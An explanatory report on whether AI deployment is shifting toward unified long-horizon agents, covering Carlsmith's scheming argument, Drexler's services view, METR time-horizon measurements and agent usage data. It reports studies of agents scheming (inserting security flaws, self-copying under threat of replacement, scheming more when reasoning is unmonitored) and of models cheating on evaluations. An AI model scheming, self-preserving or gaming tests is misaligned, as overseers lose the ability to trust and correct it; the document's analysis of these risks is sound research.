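# Measuring whether AI deployment is shifting toward unified long-horizon agents

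## What is a unified long-horizon agent, and why would a shift toward or away from it matter?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It might search a set of files, run a program, read the output and use what it finds to choose its next action. Organisations use these models in very different ways. A software company can give an agent a large job, such as moving a program from one database system to another, and look at the result the next day. An insurer can split claim handling into a dozen small jobs, give each to a separate AI component, and connect the components with ordinary software or with staff who read their output.

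A unified long-horizon agent keeps one goal and its own working state throughout a long job, with few human checks. Modular deployment uses separate AI components for short, bounded jobs that fixed software or people link together. Many real systems fall between the two.

The distinction matters to people who study AI risk because some well-known arguments that AI systems may come to deceive their developers depend on those systems being close to unified agents. If most AI work turned out to be modular, those arguments would apply to systems that few people use, which would be some evidence against that danger. A shift toward unified agents would remove that evidence.

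### Scheming and goals that outlast the task

An AI system is scheming when it behaves well in training or under observation in order to gain the chance to pursue other goals later. A scheming model might write clean, secure code throughout its testing because it expects that passing the tests will lead to release, wider access and less scrutiny. Its good test results would then be very weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a gut estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming in a model that is goal-directed, aware of its own situation, somewhat better than human-level, and trained by standard methods on diverse real-world tasks with long horizons. He thinks that training on shorter tasks might lower the risk.

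He lists three things a model needs before it can scheme. It must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must have goals about what happens after the current episode ends. And it must conclude that scoring well now will give it or other AIs power that later serves those goals.

Here, "episode" means the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If a training run lasts from the start of January to the start of July, it cannot adjust the model based on what the model's actions cause in August. The episode is therefore at most six months long, and it may be much shorter.

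The argument depends on the model having a goal that extends past the episode. In Carlsmith's toy case, developers train a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. If the model's learned goal covers only coins collected in those ten minutes, behaving well now to gain power later doesn't serve that goal, since nothing that happens later affects it. If the goal covers coins for all time and the model has situational awareness, then performing well, avoiding changes to its goals, and pursuing coins freely once training is over all serve the goal. Both goals can earn the same reward, so the developers may be unable to tell from the score which one the model has learned.

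Carlsmith expects longer training episodes to make it somewhat more likely that a model develops a goal that reaches beyond the episode. A model with practice at long tasks will be used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so training would have less to add before the model could scheme. His only other reason is a hazy intuition that a model that already plans a year ahead is more likely to go on to plan for the indefinite future. But even a month-long episode is far short of the indefinite future. He also points out that training penalises such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month.

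He also describes how developers might deliberately give an AI a goal that extends beyond the training episode. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit cannot wait a year for every reward, but it can reward actions that look likely to bring profit. If that works, the AI will have the longer-term goal the company intended. However, a judge who looks only at early actions may fail to distinguish a plan that would bring profit from one that would also cause serious harm.

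Some experimental evidence links long-term goals to scheming. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless short task, along with files and tools that would let it do damage, such as inserting a security flaw or copying itself elsewhere. They varied four things: whether the instructions gave the agent a long-term goal, whether the instructions put it under pressure (such as a threat of replacement), how much they hinted at a strategy, and what the agent's overseers could see. Across five agents, adding the long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor and moved all five into a high range, although some scheming occurred with every factor switched off.

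The result fits Carlsmith's argument, but the experiment's design weakens the support. The researchers wrote the goals into the instructions, whereas Carlsmith worries about goals that training produces without anyone asking for them. The goals, such as self-preservation and gaining influence, were also power-seeking, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeking power from the effect of having a long-term goal. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given the goal and a light hint. This biases the comparison toward finding that the goal increases scheming, and it means the rates don't show how often agents scheme in ordinary work. The agents also included older models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini. Finally, the researchers count any covert pursuit of misaligned goals as scheming, which is a looser standard than Carlsmith's.

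Carlsmith also describes how someone might get long-range results from an AI with only short-range goals. In his example, a person wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes each next step, and its only goal is the reward for that proposal. If the person can recognise a good step when shown one, the AI earns the most reward by proposing good steps, and a year of them may add up to the billion. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short horizon. He considers this quite a bit safer than building one AI with the year-long goal, but grants that someone could easily turn the short-range system into a long-range one, and that some tasks may be too hard for people to judge even step by step.

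### The services picture

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that very capable AI need not be an artificial mind with aims of its own. It could arrive as a growing collection of services that each perform one type of task, including a service that develops new services. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. A superb translation system would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but its only goal would be to translate the sentence it was given.

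Drexler's safety argument depends on the task having an end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, including staying in existence, keeping their goals intact and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for final goals that concern the future. If a system's task is limited in scope and duration, pursuing these intermediate goals brings no benefit and wastes computing power, so developers who optimise the system for its task will tend to remove this behaviour.

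He thinks the structure of a services system adds further protection. Developers can test a component separately, without wondering whether it is behaving well to serve some larger aim. They can have one system propose a plan and several others criticise it, and a single honest critic may be enough to expose a deception. They can also run fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, which makes it hard for the components to start cooperating against their users.

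Modularity alone does not guarantee these protections. Drexler says collusion is easier when components are similar, such as when they share histories and objectives. A pipeline that runs the same general-purpose model at every step fits that description rather well. He also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that people could deliberately assemble services into a dangerous agent, and that linked services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

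Drexler and Carlsmith disagree most clearly about incentives. Drexler holds that practical tasks are naturally bounded, and that a general, self-modifying agent with open-ended goals would offer customers little they could not get from services. Carlsmith expects strong demand for AI that works toward goals such as a company's profit over the coming year, and worries that step-by-step methods may lose out to training long-horizon systems directly. Records of what people build and buy can therefore provide evidence on this disagreement.

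Evidence that agents now work for a long time would not by itself refute Drexler. He was arguing against something far more ambitious than a coding agent with a day's work ahead of it, and his picture explicitly includes agents that carry out set tasks. A day-long job with a clear finish is still a bounded job. The evidence would count for more if each agent also worked unchecked, held the whole objective itself and carried its plans over from one job to the next.

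### Four properties that can come apart

Existing definitions of "agent" give limited help in drawing these distinctions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard meaning for the term. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools. The paper surveys the field under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (staying consistent across memory, context and intent). Several of these matter for scheming, but temporal coherence combines what an agent keeps in view during a job with what it keeps afterwards, and none of the five is the size of the job. Four properties are more useful for judging where deployment is heading.

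*Length of task* is the size of the job. Researchers usually express it as human-time task length, which is how long the job would take a skilled person, however long the AI takes. An agent may finish a person's day of work in an hour. Long jobs matter to the scheming argument because planning and attention to distant consequences help an agent succeed at them.

*Independence from human checks* is how much an agent does between human checkpoints, where a person approves, corrects or redirects it before it continues. Many authors would call this autonomy, but the word has other uses. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) defines autonomy by how well an agent performs as tasks become more complex. That is a matter of skill, and a highly skilled agent may still stop for approval at every step. Oversight also doesn't always restrain an agent.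 In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, several closed models schemed more when overseers monitored their actions but not their reasoning.

*Unity of goal and state* means that one agent holds both the objective and the record of progress from beginning to end. In a modular system, each component receives only its own part of these and may have no information about the overall purpose. A system with many agents can still be unified in this sense, since a lead agent can delegate tasks to a hundred others while it alone holds the goal and the plan.

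*Persistence across sessions* is whether an agent stores information in one session and uses it in a later one. Scheming involves waiting for a better opportunity, and memory would let an agent carry a plan forward until one came. But a lack of memory offers only limited protection. Carlsmith notes that a model could in principle decide, without knowing which copy it is or the date, that performing well now will probably serve its goals. If training has fixed the goal in the model itself, every new copy could reach the same conclusion without remembering earlier sessions.

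A system can score high on some of these properties and low on others, as two imaginary but ordinary examples show. In a retailer's support pipeline, one model call classifies an incoming message as a refund request, a delivery query or a complaint. Fixed code fetches the order. Another call drafts a reply, another compares the draft with the refund policy, and the software sends it. Each step would take a person a minute or two, and each component receives only its own input, so the pipeline scores near the bottom on length and unity. Yet it may answer thousands of customers overnight without any employee reading a reply, so it scores near the top on independence. If the software saves a note about each customer for the next contact, it also has a little persistence.

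An engineer might leave a coding agent alone for a day to replace an outdated library throughout a large program. The agent has one goal, keeps a running list of its changes and works without human review until evening, so it scores high on length, independence and unity. But when the engineer closes the session, the list disappears and the next day's agent starts with no memory of the work, so it scores zero on persistence. If the engineer changes one setting so that the agent must ask permission before every command, its independence score falls sharply while its length and unity scores stay the same.

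By the reasoning behind the scheming argument, the coding agent is clearly the more concerning of the two systems, even though the support pipeline might take more actions that no person reviews.

### What makes a measure a signpost

A signpost is an observable development that would make a hypothesis more likely. Here the hypothesis is that deployment is moving toward unified long-horizon agents, and the rival is that it is staying modular or becoming more so. What qualifies a reading as a signpost is a comparison of two probabilities:

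P(reading, if deployment is moving toward unified agents) ÷ P(reading, if it is not)

The reading favours the shift toward unified agents if the ratio is above one, and the modular alternative if it is below one. The further the ratio is from one, the more the reading should change an estimate. If the ratio is one, the reading is useless for this purpose, however striking it looks.

Many striking numbers fail this test. Total spending on AI would rise under either hypothesis, because successful pipelines and successful agents both cost money. Better performance on long tests is also weak evidence for the shift, because a stronger model also makes a stronger pipeline component. It shows only that the shift is possible. Continued failure on those tests would be strong evidence against the shift, since hardly anyone would deploy models on long jobs if they could not complete them at all.

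A counter-signpost is an observable development that would make the hypothesis less likely, with its interpretation fixed in advance. The interpretation has to be fixed because many developments can be read in two ways. Suppose the use of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs, doubles within a year. Someone who expects modular deployment can say that work is being split into small pieces, while someone who expects unified agents can say that one agent is now directing more work. If both choose their interpretation after seeing the figure, neither learns anything from it. They would have to agree beforehand on something more specific, such as whether the subagents report to a lead agent that holds the whole goal or pass their results to fixed software.

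Even a well-chosen signpost directly measures only the form of deployment, and inferring a model's goals from that form has its own limits.

Four of the five available kinds of measure each match one of the properties. The fifth, the share of use and revenue, measures how common agents are.

| Candidate measure | What it is meant to track | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, in tests and in real use, with the time agents run | Length of task | Whether anyone checks the work along the way |
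| Steps between human checks | Independence from human checks | Whether the steps belong to one long job or to thousands of tiny ones |
| Division of work among agents | Unity of goal and state | Whether a lead agent still holds the whole goal |
| Persistent memory | Persistence across sessions | Whether the agent stores plans or merely a user's preferences |
| Share of AI use and revenue that comes from agents | How widespread agents are | Which of the four properties those agents have |

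Task length should be measured both in tests and in actual use, because tests cover an unrepresentative sample of work. Wang and colleagues matched 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to US occupations. They found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. A model's results on long programming tests may therefore be a poor guide to the length of the tasks that managers or lawyers actually give it.

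None of the five measures tracks all four properties. Even high readings on all five would not show that unified long-horizon agents are spreading, because the readings could come from different systems. Support pipelines could account for the unreviewed steps, coding agents for the long tasks, and personal assistants for the memory. Showing that unified agents are spreading would require finding the properties together in the same systems.

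## How long are the tasks that models can complete in tests?

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. On METR's software tasks, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 has a horizon of about three and a half minutes. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of about a working week.

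Those numbers don't directly measure how long agents can work on their own, because of how METR produces them.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first assigns each task a length. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. When nobody has finished a task, or METR has asked nobody to try it, a researcher estimates the length.

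The people who do the tasks start without any background on them. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a particular program, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

The model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times. It works through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Each attempt has time and output limits, and a program scores it as pass or fail. Staff review suspicious passes for cheating before the results count.

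The last step turns the passes and fails into a curve. METR (2026) set out the calculation in a March review of its own modelling:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's actual record of passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses logarithms because the tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and on a logarithmic scale doubling a task's length is the same size step whether it goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

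Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so h is about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's 80% figure. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and

12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 12 hours × 0.099 ≈ 1.2 hours

or a little over 70 minutes. Put into the first formula, the same two values give the model a 98% chance on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task.

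Opus 4.6 therefore has a twelve-hour horizon or a seventy-minute one, depending on how much failure the user can accept. A programmer who can test finished code in a minute may accept a 50% success rate. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper on the method points out that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, especially if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones, and METR has only 228 tasks in all.

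A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would have helped only with the last group.

### Difficulty and working time

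A time horizon measures task difficulty, not the time an agent spends working, as METR states on its results page. 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, still misdescribes the test as measuring how many hours an agent can keep working without human involvement.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They type code faster, often write it in one go where a person would revise, and need to look up fewer things. METR doesn't publish the agents' times because they vary widely with the setup and the company that serves the model.

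An agent can also run for a long time without doing anything that calls for long-range planning, for example by spending all night repeating the same steps on a job that a person would finish in an hour. Human-time task length better indicates how much planning a job needs, while run time better indicates how long an agent is active between human messages.

The METR researcher argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if the agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

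### The readings since 2025

METR introduced the method in March 2025. Across models released since 2019, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, and the pace may have quickened to every four months in 2024. Nearly all the tasks involved software or research. That July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in these domains also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed widely. Horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

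In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time for models' time horizons stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. This was mainly because the tasks changed, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

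Within months, the new suite had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours and called the suite nearly saturated. It contained no task longer than 30 hours, so once a model passed most of the long ones, the data did little to constrain its curve at longer task lengths. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in mid-January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

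METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and reports tests of public models relevant to how much AI could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on reporting by The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

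A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise in a year. This is much faster than the original rate of one doubling every seven months. It isn't clearly a further acceleration, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent doubling times that METR calculated in January.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 1.1 |
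| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 1.1 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – | November 2026 |

The first five rows are METR's January values. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve too shallow, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 row includes this correction. METR also doesn't measure every release. Its results page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a measurement.

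The November results were weaker on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models a year earlier were clearly below it. The two statements seem hard to reconcile, but the second at least suggests that models are improving at this work from a low starting point. Models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

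### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the criticism of the horizons concerns the long tasks, which matter most for frontier models and have the weakest data. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that would take eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks between two and four hours in the original suite, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and argues that a company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in that range, and the essay suggests this may be because its developer was holding back dangerous cyber skills.

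A few tasks can substantially change METR's estimate of a model's time horizon. When METR left out the tasks whose contents are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks at which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the research ones. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often by a factor of two in either direction.

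The task lengths are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate is too high. One rough correction for this cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size.

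Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, making the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, but a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested, and if it did, that could also change the doubling time.

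Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The logistic curve allows for almost no such failures, so a few of them flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edit only turned failures into passes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

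METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models best predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons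 passed through this flat range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from the scale. The flat range does not explain the later rise from one hour to a working week.

Errors of this size matter less than they seem to when judging what is feasible to deploy. At the November rate, overestimating the horizon by a factor of two shifts the estimated date at which models reach a given task length by less than four months. METR defends its method on similar grounds. Its researcher says the slope of the long-run trend was always the important result, and has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

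A more serious problem is that the tasks are much tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and ends in something a program can score. METR accepts this criticism, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Developers can also train models on anything a program can score, so these tests will tend to overstate the models' ability on other work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same criticism, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google in which models manage far shorter tasks than extrapolations from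 METR's chart suggest.

The time a task takes people may not predict how hard it is for models in every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect hours of work. The METR researcher says they still don't know why.

Cheating has made time horizons harder to measure. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same basic scaffold. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored those attempts, and 新智元 gives figures of both 11.3 and 270 hours. METR adds that the wording of the scaffold's prompts can influence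 how often a model cheats.

Cheating on a test weakens the measure, because a pass on a forty-hour task is evidence of long-range work only if the model did forty hours' worth of work. Cheating is not scheming in the sense used here, since a model can do it with no goal beyond the score.

### What a horizon shows about unity

METR's definition of a task does not count a batch of short, independent problems as one long task. It treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand separate model calls, could take one problem each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

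Success on such tasks is therefore some evidence that a model can keep track of its goal and working state throughout a long job. The evidence is imperfect because METR excludes only jobs that are trivial to split, so a clever engineer might still find a way to divide a debugging job among several components. The test also doesn't compare a single agent with a well-built pipeline.

The tests also fix in advance most of the conditions that a study of deployment needs to measure. An agent gets the whole task, works without a person to consult, and starts each attempt afresh. A rising horizon therefore can't show whether customers set up their systems the same way. For example, a company could use a model with a forty-hour horizon to sort incoming email one message at a time.

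Very long horizons are even harder to interpret. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and a manager, but METR's original suite had no tasks with repeated human interaction. The METR researcher asks whether a model with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback over those three years or could do the whole job alone, but the tests did not establish which.

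Even if a model's long time horizon is reliable, businesses still have a reason to divide their work. Suppose a firm has a twelve-hour job that splits cleanly into twelve one-hour parts, and uses a model with the Opus 4.6 curve from the worked example. If the whole job is as hard as METR's twelve-hour tasks, the model has a 50% chance of completing it in one go. If a person instead checks each part as it arrives, each has an 82% chance of passing, so about two of the twelve will need repair, and the firm will know which ones. Many firms would choose to divide the job if checking were cheap. They can't do this with jobs that don't split, which are the kind METR selects for its tasks. How much paid work resembles those tasks depends on what people actually give to agents.

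## How long do agents work alone in real use, and on what size of task?

A company that sells an agent can record how long the agent works after each instruction, and can have a model classify what people ask for. Anthropic has published run times for its coding agent, Claude Code, which works only very briefly after most instructions. OpenAI has published estimates of the size of customers' requests to its agent, which have grown larger, and of how often agents complete tasks given by its own researchers. On research tasks that would take a person half a day or more, agents working without help still fail more often than they succeed.

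### Turn length in Claude Code

The run times come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models through Claude Code and the public API, the interface that customers' own programs use to call a model. The researchers could measure run time only in Claude Code because they have no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session. Six hours of work by a customer's agent looks much like a stream of unrelated requests.

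Claude Code run times are seriously limited as evidence of how AI is deployed, because they cover only people who have already decided to use an agent. An insurer's pipeline of small components would normally call the model through the API, so it wouldn't appear in the run times, however common such pipelines became.

The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

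The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic considers these extreme turns more revealing than the median because they come from the most ambitious uses. That is reasonable for seeing where use may be heading, but one turn in a thousand is a poor guide to what most people do. The median is also flawed because it counts a ten-second turn and a one-hour turn equally. A single 45-minute turn takes up as much agent time as sixty 45-second turns. The share of all agent time spent in long turns would be a better measure of deployment than either percentile.

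The researchers conclude that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. They note that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas turn length should have jumped with each new release if the models' abilities alone set it. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December 2025, while people stepped in less often. The researchers also cite METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, against about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile turn. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because only the 42-minute figure measures how long the model ran.

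The smooth growth is decent evidence that something besides new models lengthens turns. It could be growing trust, as Anthropic suggests, but the company also improves the product daily, and users may need months to discover what a new model can do. None of this measures how much more autonomy the models could have handled. Trust and success rose together among Anthropic's staff, which is encouraging, but many of them are experts on the tool, so this doesn't establish how much capacity goes unused elsewhere.

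A turn may also be short because the task is small, such as moving a button, rather than because the user is holding the agent back. If most demand is for small tasks, the gap between what models can do and what people ask of them could last for years, roughly as Drexler's argument about bounded tasks would predict. Anthropic's interpretation implies instead that the gap should close as people gain experience. The turn lengths collected so far are consistent with both views.

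### Why turns can shorten while autonomy grows

A faster model finishes the same work sooner. Anthropic gives the example of a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A 50-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 20 minutes in fast mode, even though the size of the job and how closely anyone watched it stayed the same.

Better models can also finish sooner by taking a more direct route. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Judged by run time alone, the newer model would seem to do less on its own. Subagents can similarly shorten the total run time, because several can work at once.

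New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if nobody changes how they work. In an invented example, experienced users take half of all turns, and two in every thousand of their turns last more than 45 minutes, while newcomers' turns never do. One in a thousand of all turns then lasts more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If more newcomers join and double the number of users, and everyone takes the same number of turns, experienced users' share of turns falls to a quarter. Only one turn in two thousand then lasts more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls, even though experienced users give the agent as much freedom as before.

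A similar effect may explain the decline in early 2026, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people returning from the holidays replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work.

Long turns are also hard to interpret, because the agent may spend much of the time waiting for slow software tests. A study could address most of these problems by following the same users over time and reporting how long each job would take a person alongside the agent's run time.

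Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This suggests that long stretches of agent work depend partly on how well the user can specify the job.

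Anthropic also found that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. This average doesn't show how long a typical job is, because 20 hours could be a few very long turns or 1,600 turns of 45 seconds. OpenAI's published run times for its own agent don't show this either, because they are daily totals across all of a user's agents.

### How large are the jobs people hand over?

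*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examines the size of requests to Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. In December 2025, 2.1% of active individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

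The researchers had a model estimate, from the text of each request, how long an experienced person would need to do the job without AI. They did not time anyone doing these jobs. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact. A constant error would have little effect on the trend, but people may also have started writing longer and more detailed requests, and a model might mistake some of that detail for extra work.

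The estimate measures the size of the task a person requested, which may be much larger than what the agent delivered. If someone asks for an accounting system, a skilled programmer would need weeks to build it properly, but the agent might return a rough demonstration after ten minutes, or give up. The classifier would put the request in the top band in either case.

The sample was small: 0.1% of individual accounts, chosen at random from those whose owners let OpenAI use their data for training. It excluded business and enterprise accounts, and probably also many professionals who work on confidential code and would refuse that permission. The data for February and March are partial, which matters less when comparing December with May.

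A bigger problem is that the measure counts users who sent *at least one* large request. The more requests people send, the more likely it is that one of them will be large, even if the typical request stays the same. If each request has probability p of being that large, and a user sends n requests in a month, then

P(at least one large request) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the probability p that any given request is large is 0.5%. A user who sends four requests a month then has a 2% chance of sending at least one large one, since 1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 0.02. A user who sends 60 has a 26% chance, since 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26. Going from 4 requests a month to 60 would therefore produce almost exactly the rise that OpenAI reported, even if each request were no more likely to be large. The numbers 4, 60 and 0.5% are invented, and the real ones could be quite different.

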